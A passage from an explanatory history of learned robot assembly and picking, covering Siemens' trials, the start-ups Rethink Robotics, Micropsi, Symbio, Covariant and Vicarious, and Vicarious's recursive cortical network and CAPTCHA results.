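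The policy had learned a kind of search. When the team switched off its randomness, so that it always made its most likely movement, success on the plug with 3 mm errors dropped from 100% to 44%. With the randomness on, the plug jiggled around the point of contact and usually worked itself free when it caught. The team also had to vary the simulated tasks by the right amount. With too little variation, the real robot drifted away from the socket, and with too much, it sometimes never succeeded during practice and so had nothing to learn from. Schoettler and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the engineering work from modelling the physics to designing the simulated tasks. This saves work only if one simulation serves many products, and the team had demonstrated two.

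### After 2020

Several of the researchers kept working on the problem elsewhere. Jianlan Luo, who worked on the 2018 and 2019 studies, led a larger study of learned industrial insertion at Alphabet. In 2024, he and Sergey Levine, the senior Berkeley researcher, released *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots. Levine also co-founded Physical Intelligence, whose model Siemens adapted for packaging at its Erlangen factory.

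Researchers still use residual learning too, though now often for a different purpose. In the Siemens work, it corrected a controller an engineer had written. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), later methods use it to correct a policy learned from human demonstrations. *Res-HIL* also has a person step in where that policy fails, so that the robot does not have to discover the right correction by itself.

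### What Siemens sold

The robot AI that Siemens brought to market was for picking. By May 2023 it was offering Simatic Robot Pick AI for picking goods in warehouses. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Robot Pick AI* (2023) describes it as pre-trained vision software that chooses where to grip unfamiliar items. It outputs a position and an approach angle for a suction gripper, according to Universal Robots' *SIMATIC Robot Pick AI*. The warehouse-equipment maker Mecalux built Siemens' software into its picking robots. The 2025 Pro version, also for picking, added support for grippers with several suction cups.

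All of this is learned perception. Neither version of Pick AI controls an insertion, and their advertised functions don't include the residual method from the connector studies. Siemens' *Bin picking* describes a company robotics team in Berkeley whose work did go into a product. The team had made more than 40 inventions in over six years. One of them, a bin-picking method by Ines Ugalde Diaz and her colleagues that adapts to different grippers, became the basis for the next Pick AI.

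Picking was probably easier to sell than connector insertion because customers do not have to train anything. Pick AI works without examples or design files of their items. The 2019 connector policies had to be trained on the real socket, and the 2020 version still needed up to 20 attempts for each new part and a robot that could detect whether it had succeeded. Siemens also partnered with Intrinsic for robot software beyond picking.

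### Trials in Siemens' own factories

Since 2025 Siemens has tried newer kinds of learned robots in its own plants, mostly at the electronics factory in Erlangen. The best-documented is the packaging trial by Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, in which a robot put bags of accessories into boxes and fell short of the team's expectations. In April 2026 Cedrik Neike, who heads Siemens' factory-automation business, presented what looks like the same application to the press as end-of-line packaging for Sinamics drives, the company's motor controllers (Neike 2026, *Making AI real*). He promised a "high ROI" (return on investment) from automating such tasks, but his slides contain no success rate or cycle time.

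Another trial at Erlangen used a humanoid robot, the HMND 01 Alpha, from the British start-up Humanoid. It has two arms but rolls on wheels, and heise online reports that it used two-finger grippers instead of its humanlike hands. The robot took plastic crates, or totes, from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down where workers could collect them. Siemens (2026) reported 60 totes an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%, and said the robot had met all its targets.

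These targets were modest. At 60 totes an hour, the robot would handle 480 in eight hours, and a 90% success rate would mean 48 failures. The robot also had help during those eight hours. The longest autonomous run reported in Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026) lasted "more than 30 minutes", during a two-week stay at the factory. At one tote a minute, that is about 30 totes. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of handling 30 in a row without a failure, so this one either did much better than 90% during that run or recovered from some of its mistakes unaided.

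Siemens used the word "deploying" in the headline of its press release, but it also called the project a proof of concept. The work lasted two weeks and had a fixed end date, so it was a pilot. The task was also logistics rather than assembly. Moving totes takes less precision than inserting any of the connectors from 2019, because a tote can land a centimetre to one side and still be in the right place.

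Siemens came closer to manufacturing at the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, where it exhibited a humanoid as part of a flexible production line for shoes, according to DailyCADCAM's *Siemens at Hannover Messe* (2026). The exhibit was a demonstration, regardless of how much of the shoemaking the robot did.

In the autumn Siemens turned to incoming goods. Electronic components arrive at Erlangen on reels, which have to be unpacked before they can feed the machines that place the components on circuit boards. Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, reported in November that Siemens was developing robots to do the unpacking. It is a reasonable job for a learned policy because the boxes vary. Elektronikpraxis' *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens* puts the volume across the company at about 5.3 million reels a year in 600,000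 packages. The unpacking robots supply the assembly line, but conventional placement machines do the assembly.

None of these factory trials tested assembly. When Siemens presented its AI work at Erlangen in October 2026, the headline results were a virtual production ramp-up, which it said cut engineering effort by up to 85%, and AI agents for production planning, which it said saved up to 20% in costs. Learned assembly was not among them. At an event that month, Neike put current factory automation at 30% to 40%, and EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026) reports a forecast of 70% to 80%. A rise that large would presumably have to include much of the assembly that people now do by hand.

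Siemens may already have robots with learned skills in regular production. Kal Mos, who leads research at its Foundational Technologies division, told the trade magazine Machine Design in 2026 (*Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds*) that some prototypes were doing productive work in Siemens factories. He calls them "flexible robots" because people give them a job and leave them to work out the steps. Operators train them by remote control, repeating a task hundreds of times. The tasks Mos discussed were handling soft items and bagging, and he did not say how many robots were in use or how often they succeeded. He said Siemens prefers a few narrowly defined uses to general-purpose robots, and that a fully autonomous robot "doesn't exist in reality yet".

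## 2012 to 2025: start-ups that set out to change factory work

Rethink Robotics, a Boston start-up, made the Sawyer arm used in the Siemens and Berkeley connector experiments, but it closed before the 2019 connector study appeared. It was one of several start-ups that tried to sell factories robots, or robot software, for jobs that conventional programming handled badly. The table compares four of them. A fifth, Vicarious, was sold in 2022.

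| | Rethink Robotics | Micropsi Industries | Symbio Robotics | Covariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2008 | 2014 | 2014 | 2017, as Embodied Intelligence |
| Money raised | $149.5 million | About $39 million | $30 million by 2021 | $222 million |
| Assembly work offered | Light factory work of many kinds | Plugging in cables and connectors, driving screws | Fitting together vehicle parts | Electronics and cable assembly (2017 plan) |
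| Learned part | Very little | Camera-guided movement near the target | How to wiggle parts into place | How to pick unfamiliar objects |
| Programmed part | The task, which a worker taught by moving the arms | The rest of the robot's cycle | The rest of the task, in Python | Unclear |
| Named customers | Rapid-Line, Cox Container, Du-Co Ceramics | BSH, ZF, Siemens Energy | Ford, Toyota, Nissan | Obeta, Radial, Otto Group |
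| Outcome | Closed in 2018; Hahn Group bought its technology | Best-documented work is testing and handling; became a US company in 2024 | Assembly in production at Ford; later history unclear | Moved to warehouse picking; three founders joined Amazon in 2024 |

### Rethink Robotics and the springs in its joints

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, started Rethink Robotics with Ann Whittaker. The company launched the two-armed Baxter in 2012 and the one-armed Sawyer in 2015. Robohub's *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* (2018) reports that a user could show Baxter an object to memorise and teach it a task by moving its arms. This is closer to simplified waypoint programming than to a trained policy. Rethink's record therefore shows whether factories would buy a robot because it was easy to teach, but provides little evidence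 about robot learning.

Most of the trouble came from the joints. In an ordinary robot arm, a motor and gearbox turn the joint directly. Rethink put a spring between the gearbox and the joint, an arrangement called a series elastic actuator. The spring softened collisions with people and also served as a force sensor, because the torque τ on a spring is proportional to the angle θ by which it twists:

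τ = kθ

The constant k is the spring's stiffness. A softer spring twists further under the same load, which makes small forces easier to measure but also lets the arm move further from where the motor put it. A twist of θ moves a gripper at distance L from the joint by about Lθ. At a reach of one metre, a twist of 0.1 degrees moves the gripper 1.7 mm, several times the clearance of an industrial connector. Software can measure the twist and correct for it, but it must do this while the arm is swinging on its springs. Ilian Bonev, a specialist in robot precision, told Crowe for *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (2018) that this is extremely difficult, especially when the robot also has to be fast.

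Rethink had chosen springs partly to save money, since they allowed lighter motors and cheaper gearboxes. Paul Maeder, an early investor and board member, put the price of a Sawyer with accessories at about $26,000, according to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*. Robots from Rethink's Danish competitor Universal Robots started closer to $50,000. But the software to compensate for the springs cost more, and Rethink could not remove them without designing a new robot, so it looked for work that needed less precision. By Maeder's account, that ruled out packaging and most assembly and left machine tending, the loading and unloading of machine tools.

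Even machine tending proved difficult. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters for it in 2015. The robots missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting them. Cox Container in Alabama was happier with its Sawyer, which packed empty plastic containers into a bin, though the company had to ask a local machine shop to make the gripper. Of the four customers ASME interviewed, only Cox was still using Rethink robots.

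Numatic Engineering, a Californian integrator, sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months of offering them. It then added Universal Robots' products and sold one in the first week and 18 in the first year. By September 2015 Rethink had sold just over 1,000 robots, many of them to universities, where Baxter was popular for research. Universal Robots had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year.

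Rethink closed on 3 October 2018, after a sale fell through. Maeder said the buyer, a Chinese company, feared that the US government would block the deal on security grounds. Later that month Hahn Group, a German automation firm that already distributed Sawyer, bought the patents and other technology. Rethink's chief executive, Scott Eckert, said the company had come out "a little early" with an innovative product, according to Design & Development Today's *Rethink Robotics Closes its Doors Amid Sluggish Sales*. His explanation is hard to accept given the distributors' figures, because Universal Robots was selling to the same small and medium-sized manufacturers at the same time.

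### How Micropsi's camera-guided control works

Micropsi Industries, founded in Berlin, avoided Rethink's hardware problem by selling an add-on for other companies' robots. In *Q&A* (Crowe, 2018), co-founder Ronnie Vuine said that the company's customers were factories doing assembly work and that its product, MIRAI, was best at insertion and positioning. He recommended using it only for the small areas of a job "where it gets fiddly" and programming the rest in the ordinary way.

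The MIRAI manual from Micropsi Industries explains how to do this. A camera and a force sensor go on the robot's wrist, and the worker controls training from a tablet. The worker can train two kinds of "skill", the company's name for a policy. A positioning skill brings the tool to an exact place relative to something the camera can see, such as a spot just above a socket. To record one:

1. The worker guides the tool to the position where the robot should stop.
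2. For about a minute, the worker moves the robot around that position in spirals while the camera records, spending most of the time close to the target. The target object has to stay still.
3. The worker lets go, and the robot returns to the target by itself.
4. The worker moves the object, changes the lighting or swaps in a slightly different part, and records again. Five recordings are the minimum.
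5. The worker sends the recordings to Micropsi's cloud service, which trains the network and sends back the finished skill.

Nobody has to label the pictures. For each picture I, the robot knows its tool's position p from its joint angles, and it stored the target position p* at the start. The movement that would have brought the tool back is therefore p* − p. Micropsi does not give its training formula in the manual, but this procedure supplies what a network f needs to learn

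f(I) ≈ p* − p

Moving in spirals is efficient because every point on the path is a useful example. If the camera records at 15 pictures a second, the rate at which MIRAI runs, one minute of spiralling yields 900 examples. A five-second demonstration of the direct route would yield 75, nearly all along one line.

In operation, the network predicts a new movement from each picture, so it can correct its earlier errors. Suppose the tool starts 10 mm from the target and every prediction is wrong by 20% of the remaining distance. If the robot completes each movement, it is 2 mm away after the first, 0.4 mm after the second and 0.08 mm after the third. A system that measured only once, with the same 20% error, would stop 2 mm away. In practice, the camera's resolution limits how far the error can shrink, and the robot may complete only part of each movement before the next picture.

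A positioning skill is close to learned perception repeated many times a second. Once the skill has lined up the plug, the robot's own program can insert it by pushing straight down.

A motion skill covers more of the job, including contact. The manual recommends it for plugging in cables, following a contour or picking parts from a moving conveyor. The worker demonstrates the whole movement from many starting points. A simple skill starts to work after about 50 recordings and usually becomes robust after about 200. About 50 of the 200 should be recovery recordings, which start slightly off course and show the way back, because ordinary demonstrations lack such examples.

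The manual also tells workers never to demonstrate two different routes to the same goal. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the single answer with the smallest average squared error is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. According to the manual, MIRAI also will not learn a task if a person watching the video feed could not tell how to proceed. It would probably not learn to handle a pin that catches deep inside a housing, out of the camera's view.

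The robot's own program calls the skill like a subroutine. The worker chooses whether the skill returns control when the tool meets a set force, reaches its target or slows down, or when the camera image matches the end of the training recordings. The default confidence threshold for an image match is 0.7. A later version, MIRAI 2, can also stop when it detects unexpected conditions, so that the program can respond or alert a worker. According to Micropsi Industries' *AI motion-guidance for robots*, most MIRAI 2 skills no longer need the force sensor. This lowers the cost but makes the skills rely more on the camera.

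### What Micropsi's customers used it for

Micropsi demonstrated insertion repeatedly. At a Munich trade fair in 2023, a KUKA robot with MIRAI plugged in electrical connectors, and KUKA (2023) wrote that 20 minutes of recording was enough for such a task. That year Micropsi also worked with a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg on inserting memory modules with a Fanuc robot (Micropsi Industries, 2023).

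Micropsi Industries' best-documented production deployment was in leak testing. BSH, the maker of Bosch and Siemens household appliances, used MIRAI at a refrigerator plant in Spain. The robot moves a probe along soldered joints in the cooling pipes to check for leaking refrigerant. People had always done this job because the pipes vary in position and appearance and the probe has to pass within a millimetre of them, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Micropsi Industries automates 'fridge sniffing' with AI-supported robot control system* (2021). Micropsi Industries reports in *Bosch Siemens Hausgeräte (BSH)* that the system runs in series production 24 hours a day, six days a week.

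This is real evidence for learned motion on a factory floor. But the robot inspects joints that something else has already soldered, which isn't assembly, and it can try again if its probe stops a millimetre short. At the car-parts supplier ZF, the robot's task was also not assembly but picking metal rings from a crate and placing them on a conveyor. Micropsi Industries' *ZF Pick and place* says it did this faster and more reliably than conventional systems.

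Other customers may have used MIRAI to join parts. Today's Medical Developments' *Micropsi Industries*, a report on the company's $30 million funding round, lists assembly among MIRAI's uses and Siemens Energy among the company's customers, but does not link Siemens Energy to assembly. Kai Lembke of HWL Löttechnik ("Löttechnik" is German for soldering technology) praised MIRAI for cutting cycle times by 20% without experienced programmers, but did not name the task.

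In December 2023 Gary Jackson replaced Vuine as chief executive of Micropsi Industries, and Vuine moved to product development. The company became a US company in September 2024, with headquarters in San Francisco, to be closer to its American customers, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *AI-Robotics Software Leader Micropsi Industries Becomes U.S.-Based Company* (2024). It has also said it is looking beyond manufacturing to laboratory automation and logistics. It is unclear how the business has done since the move.

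### Symbio and the transmission line at Ford

Symbio Robotics, based in Emeryville, California, put learned assembly into production. It launched publicly in February 2021 with $30 million in funding and Nissan and Toyota as customers. Its product, SymbioDCS, is a software layer between the programmer and the robot, with tools for writing robot programs in Python. The company said the software would make existing industrial robots faster and more flexible. Its chief executive, Max Reynolds, described the offer to car makers as "improving the efficiency of their automation" in TechCrunch's *Symbio is working with Toyota and Nissan to increase robotic assembly efficiency*.

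The clearest case is Ford's transmission plant in Livonia, Michigan, where robots install torque converters, the heavy fluid couplings that carry power from the engine to an automatic gearbox. Workers used to lift them in by hand. Robotics 24/7 reports that Ford had already automated the step and that Symbio's software was meant to help the robot do it more efficiently. Knight writes in a WIRED report, excerpted in *Symbio Robotics*, that the system learns from previous attempts how to wiggle the pieces into place. That part of the line runs 15% faster as a result.

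Wiggling parts into place is a kind of search, and in the 2020 Siemens and Berkeley experiments, a learned search also beat fixed patterns on a difficult part. At Ford, the gain was in speed. A station that completes one transmission a minute makes 960 in a 16-hour day, and a 15% increase would raise that to 1,104 if the rest of the line could keep up.

Symbio also had an easier sale than a company offering a new robot station. Ford had already paid for the robots, the safety cage and the conveyor, so the software only had to do better than the program it replaced. If it didn't, a factory could presumably go back to the old program. Symbio's work at Livonia is therefore good evidence that learning can improve assembly that is already automated, but it provides little evidence that learning can take over steps people still do by hand.

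Symbio also worked on large production lines at Toyota. MfgRobots' *Symbio Robotics Unveils AI‑Powered Automation on Toyota's High‑Volume Lines* lists the Camry, RAV4, Sequoia and Tundra lines. The public accounts of these projects come largely from Symbio. The Ford figure is a single result, with no failure rate or explanation of how it was measured. It is also unclear whether the Ford and Toyota systems are still running.

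### Covariant's move from factories to warehouses

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for robot learning, founded Covariant in 2017 as Embodied Intelligence with his former students Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Abbeel told MIT Technology Review that the aim was to bring new research to robotics and manufacturing (*These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots*, 2017). Its plans included assembling electronic components, handling wires, cables and fabrics, and picking complex shapes out of bins.

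A person wearing a virtual-reality headset would control the robot from the robot's point of view, and the robot would learn from the recordings. The team had used this method to teach a robot to put a peg in a hole. R&D World reported Abbeel's estimate that one day of demonstrations might be enough to teach a skill. The company also hoped to let factory robots install car parts that differed slightly from those they had handled before.

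The founders then spent nearly a year talking to possible customers. By January 2020 the company had a new name and a robot that had worked for four months in a German warehouse. Knapp, an Austrian warehouse-automation company, had installed it for the electrical wholesaler Obeta. The learned skill was now picking, which meant the robot had to choose how to lift items from a bin even if it had never encountered them.

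The robot maker ABB was looking for a warehouse automation partner and sent Covariant and its competitors boxes of objects to pick. Only Covariant's system repeatedly picked everything, according to ABB's Marc Segura in *AI Helps Warehouse Robots Pick Up New Tricks*. ABB became a partner in February 2020. Radial, a logistics company, and the retailer Otto followed in 2023. In March 2024 Covariant released RFM-1, a robot foundation model trained on text, images, video and data from its warehouse robots.

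On 30 August 2024, Amazon announced that it would hire Abbeel, Chen and Duan, and praised the team's work on warehouse automation. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models, so Covariant could in principle license them to others too. GeekWire reported that about a quarter of Covariant's employees were expected to follow the founders and that the company would carry on independently.

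A whistleblower later told US regulators that Amazon had agreed to pay $380 million, plus $20 million a year later. Investors had valued Covariant at $625 million in 2023. According to the complaint, the agreement restricted Covariant's sales to other companies so heavily that the start-up became a "zombie", and its structure allowed Amazon to avoid a merger review. These are allegations, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, confirmed only that it was reviewing the complaint. The people who had set out to automate electronics assembly went to work for Amazon, which mainly needs robots for its warehouses.

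### Why the companies moved away from assembly

None of these founders publicly gives one decisive reason for leaving assembly, and their customers' explanations are mostly about particular products. Covariant is the only one of the four that clearly moved from assembly to warehouses. Rethink dropped most assembly work before it closed, and Micropsi kept offering assembly while working on other things. Five possible explanations are worth checking against the companies' records.

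Hardware limits explain Rethink's record very well and the other companies' records poorly. Rethink's investor and distributors all blamed its imprecise arms. Micropsi and Covariant used conventional arms from established makers, which return to a stored position accurately enough for many insertions. Their grippers may have limited them, since assembly often needs a special tool for each part, while a suction cup can lift many different goods. Covariant was poorly equipped to design such tools at first. Chen recalled in TechCrunch's *Covariant's CEO on building AI that helps robots learn* that its first hires were all AI researchers, with no mechanical engineers.

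Reliability is a plausible reason for start-ups to choose picking over assembly, but there is little direct evidence for it. A failed pick does less harm than a failed insertion, so a 99% success rate is a good reason to choose picking. Warehouses still care about reliability, and consistency is what convinced ABB. The BSH installation suggests that whether a robot can safely try again matters more than whether it works in a factory.

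The cost of engineering each site probably mattered more. Covariant could train the same picking software on data from all its customers' robots, so each new warehouse improved the product for the next, but two assembly stations may have almost nothing in common. Micropsi cut this cost considerably with positioning skills that, AI Online reported, took about three hours each to set up instead of two or three days. Someone still had to build the fixture, design the gripper and satisfy the safety inspector, and Micropsi still promised that its expert engineers would help customers deploy the system. Start-ups are still trying to reduce this cost. Sunrise Robotics, for example, raised $8.5 million in seed funding in 2025 for factory robots meant to be easy to deploy (Kahn, 2025, *Easy-to-deploy industrial robot startup emerges from stealth with $8.5 million*).

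A related explanation is that too few factory stations do the same task. If a skill works at only one station, the supplier has to recover all its costs from that station. MIRAI 2 lets customers share a skill among many robots, but sharing helps only if the robots do the same job. Symbio's choice of high-volume car lines fits this explanation, because a small gain in speed there repeats on every vehicle.

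Rethink tried selling robots that could switch quickly between small jobs. Maeder said manufacturers did not move their lines often and cared little about how fast they could retrain a robot. His account casts some doubt on the hope that easy training will open up small-lot assembly, but his customers were judging a robot that was also slow and imprecise. They might have paid for quick retraining in a better robot.

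Logistics also attracted more money. Segura estimated that Covariant's picking market could grow to several billion dollars within a few years. Covariant, by then a warehouse company, raised $195 million between May 2020 and April 2023, about five times what Micropsi appears to have raised in total. Vuine told RoboticsTomorrow (2019) that MIRAI was aimed at assembly but that logistics automation had "heated up considerably".

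Even so, money cannot be the whole explanation. Rethink raised $62 million for factory robots before it sold one, so investors were willing to fund manufacturing when they found the pitch convincing. According to Intel, Abbeel and his colleagues met nearly 200 companies and concluded that warehousing and manufacturing were both promising, so they had customers to choose from in both fields. Picking was a single skill they could sell many times, and Covariant had test results to show buyers. Still, if the whistleblower's figures are right, Amazon paid about a third less than investors' valuation of the company the year before.

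## 2010 to 2022: Vicarious and its sale

Vicarious began with a goal further from factory work than those of the other start-ups. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn as flexibly as a person. George had worked at Numenta, another early AI laboratory, according to the newsletter Import AI (2022). He planned to borrow the brain's built-in assumptions. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), by George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, argues that no algorithm learns every kind of problem efficiently, so a fast learner has to start with assumptions that suit its world, and that the brain shows a workable set exists.

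Investors paid for this research for years before there was a product. In 2017 a $50 million round brought the total raised to $122 million, according to Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017). Phoenix said the new money would last until Vicarious had something to sell, and that the company was "on the cusp" of field tests with customers. Sceptics pointed out how little it had published. Vicarious (2020) announced that its first robot lines were working for several companies in North America by March 2020.

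### How the recursive cortical network recognises an object

Vicarious's main technique was the recursive cortical network (RCN), a program for recognising objects in images. RCN contains a model of how objects produce pixels and looks for the combination of objects that best accounts for the picture, whereas a typical image-recognition network learns to go straight from pixels to a label. George told NPR that RCN explains a new image "in terms of the characters it has seen before", according to The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online* (2017).

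RCN stores an object's outline separately from its surface. People can recognise a banana in rainbow colours the first time they encounter one, which suggests that the brain also keeps shape and appearance apart. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, describe the two halves of the model:

- **Contours** form a hierarchy. To represent a square, RCN combines short line segments into corners and the corners into the square. Each piece can shift a little, so RCN still recognises a distorted shape, but links between neighbouring pieces make them shift together so that the outline stays joined up.
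- **Surfaces** are a grid of patches. Neighbouring patches usually look alike unless a contour runs between them.

To recognise something, RCN passes messages up and down the hierarchy. George and colleagues illustrate this with three features (a, b and c) and three pixels (e, f and g). A pixel is on if any feature connected to it is on:

e = a or b or c

f = a or b

g = b or c

If all three pixels are on, all three features gain support in the first upward pass, because each would account for at least two of the pixels. RCN then sends messages back down, and the features compete for the same evidence. Feature b can account for all three pixels by itself, so a and c lose their support, an effect called explaining away.

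Features a and c together would also account for the pixels, but that requires two features instead of one. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the probability of b alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probability of a and c without b is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so b alone is nine times as likely. In the same way, RCN can identify what looks like an "m" in a crowded word as "un". It is not guaranteed to find the best explanation, because its network contains loops. In practice, it depends on sending the messages in a well-chosen order.

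### The CAPTCHA result

Vicarious tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. In 2013 it announced that its software could read them 90% of the time. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had received as many as 50 such claims in a decade, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Vicarious did not publish the details until October 2017, in *Science*.

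A single RCN model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and between 57% and 65% of those from three other providers, according to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017). Tuning a model to one style raised the rate to as much as 90%. Inside Science reported that people solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs. Security specialists consider a CAPTCHA ineffective once a program can solve it 1% of the time, a threshold RCN far exceeded on all four.

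The more important claim was that RCN needed little training data. It needed only five examples of each character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. The examples were clean letters in representative fonts, according to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of related research, so RCN did not have to learn from large sets of distorted ones. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, the *Science* paper, reports that in a separate test on text in photographs, RCN beat deep neural networks with 300 times less data.

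A year later this advantage looked much smaller. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed, 2018) reported results for a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, trained on 475 reCAPTCHAs from Vicarious's dataset. On 5,000 test images it got 12.3% wrong, compared with 33.4% for RCN and 12.6% for people. It also had to tell capitals from small letters, which RCN did not. The researchers warped the training images and inverted their colours to extend the data, but a smaller network trained without these changes still got only 21.7% wrong.

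So a conventional network could learn the task from a few hundred images. But it was trained and tested on the same style of CAPTCHA, so the result does not refute Vicarious's other claim, that RCN copes better with changes missing from its training. In the company's own experiments, convolutional networks did badly when the letters were spaced slightly further apart, while RCN did not. This matters in factories too, because lighting and packaging change after the robot has been trained.

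### What went into the robots

It is unclear how much of this research reached customers. In *Technology*, Vicarious described its robots as combining ordinary machine learning with "proprietary neuroscience-based AI" and claimed that they needed 6,000 times less training data than competitors' robots. Its source for that number was *Generative Shape Models* (2016), a Vicarious paper about reading text in photographs. It cited the CAPTCHA paper for the claim that its robots generalised better, but neither paper is evidence about robots. It also cited a 2019 paper on robots that transfer a learned concept to new tasks, but did not say whether customers' machines used either that method or RCN.

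The working parts Vicarious described were more conventional. A vision system found each object's boundary, estimated its shape and chose where to grip it, even if the object was new. RCN can find boundaries, but so can many other methods. For insertion, the robots relied on careful camera calibration and visual servoing, which repeatedly corrects a movement using camera images. Vicarious gave the tolerance as 1 mm, which is enough to clip a product into plastic packaging but more than twice the clearance of the industrial connectors in *SHaRe-RL*. Vicarious also bought Akasha Imaging, a company with its own AI vision system, so some of the later perception software may have come from Akasha.

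Most of this is learned perception. The best hint of learned motion is a remark by a customer, Gregg Zegras of Pitney Bowes, that it was "remarkable to watch a robotic arm actually improve its performance through practice". But an arm that was only getting better at choosing where to grip would look the same to an onlooker.

### Robots paid for by the piece

Vicarious acted as its own system integrator. According to its *Intelligent automation at zero CapEx*, customers paid nothing up front, paid a flat fee for each unit the robots processed successfully, and could return the robots when the work ended.

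Vicarious argued that suppliers price an industrial robot for a working life of about 87,000 hours, or 17.5 years at 16 hours a day, six days a week. A manufacturer that changes its product every year would use about 5,000 of those hours before needing something different. Renting shifted this problem from the customer to Vicarious, which earned nothing while a line was down and had to find new work for returned robots. The company also programmed each robot for a particular job, according to PYMNTS's *Vicarious*, an interview with Phoenix, so moving one to another customer required more engineering. Vicarious hoped to keep the cost of that engineering low by building every application from the same software library.

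Most of Vicarious' documented work was kitting, which here meant packing finished products into a box rather than supplying parts to an assembly line. The figures below come from the company's *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020), Vicarious (2021) and its *Case Studies*. The customers' statements also appeared on Vicarious' website, but none includes a performance figure.

| Customer | Robots' work | Vicarious's figures | Customer's statement |
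|---|---|---|---|
| Pitney Bowes, logistics | Packing subscription boxes | About 15 new items and 200 box configurations a month; cost per unit down about 35% | Automated work it had been unable to automate before |
| Case Mason, contract packing | Packing Sephora's monthly cosmetics boxes | More than 500,000 boxes; cost down 25%; labour hours down 80% | The line was flexible, cost-effective and met its quality standards |
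| Shastha Foods | Repetitive tasks | Labour costs down 27% | Had wanted to automate for five years but could not justify buying robots |

These were production deployments, since the boxes went to paying subscribers. Their size is harder to judge. Vicarious did not publish how many robots it ran, how many items they packed per hour or how often they failed. It reported a 35% cut in cycle time at Pitney Bowes without giving the time before or after, and it did not say how long the 500,000 boxes took.

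The Case Mason figures imply an upper limit on Vicarious's fee. If packing had cost $100, all of it labour, an 80% cut in hours at the same wages would have reduced labour to $20. The new total was $75, which leaves at most $55 for the fee, and Vicarious had to pay for the robots, installation, repairs and engineers out of that.

Vicarious mentioned assembly only in lists of what it could do. Its 2020 announcement included "assembling circuit board components" among the applications the company had built, and its job advertisement, *Electromechanical Technician*, listed assembly first among the uses of its systems. Neither named an assembly customer. The "tight-fit insertion" in Vicarious' *Bring intelligent automation to your business* was for repacking goods into cases. Its joint product with the warehouse-robot maker GreyOrange was for picking clothes, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *GreyOrange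 and Vicarious Launch Autonomous Vertical Picking Solution*. Vicarious may well have built a circuit-board station, but there is no public sign that a factory relied on one.

### The sale in April 2022

In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial-robot software company, agreed to buy the Vicarious business. Phoenix and a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff went to Intrinsic. George and a smaller team joined DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, according to Intrinsic's *mission momentum*. Import AI called the split "slightly strange" for a company that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence.

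Vicarious had raised $250 million by the time Intrinsic bought it, more than Covariant raised. ChannelE2E reported in *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) that the companies did not disclose the terms. The price does not seem to have been made public since, and The American Bazaar gave no figure when it mentioned the purchase in 2026. Without the price, outsiders cannot tell whether the investors got their money back.

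Vicarious had arguably failed as a business. After 12 years it had not built AGI, and it had only a few publicly documented customers. Phoenix had expected the 2017 round to fund the company until it had a commercial product, and it did, but Vicarious then raised up to $100 million more within about two years of announcing its first live lines. A month before the sale, Pitney Bowes agreed to pay Ambi Robotics $23 million over four years for robots as a service, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Pitney Bowes and Ambi Robotics Sign $23 Million Deployment Expansion* (2022). Those robots sort parcels, so Vicarious had not necessarily lost a contract. But Ambi was selling robots for one task to many sites, while Vicarious was working on kitting, pallets, clothes and machine tools at once.

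Alphabet also gained useful staff. Phoenix became Intrinsic's chief product and revenue officer, and Akasha's former head, Kartik Venkataraman, took charge of engineering applications. They brought a large group of colleagues, some of whom had presumably kept robots running in customers' buildings. Until then, Intrinsic had mostly run pilots with a handful of manufacturers. The public record best fits a company that failed to support itself but employed people worth hiring.

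The 2025 paper by George and colleagues at Google DeepMind returns to neuroscience, using RCN to propose how circuits in the visual cortex work. It does not deal with robots. Three of its six authors had also worked on the CAPTCHA paper.

The rental service seems to have ended, or at least stopped being the main business. Intrinsic announced that the combined team would build a software platform for people who program robots. That platform became Flowstate, and the Vicarious website now directs visitors to Intrinsic. Neither company has said publicly whether Pitney Bowes, Case Mason and Shastha Foods kept their robots.

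## 2021 to 2026: Intrinsic, from Alphabet company to Google unit

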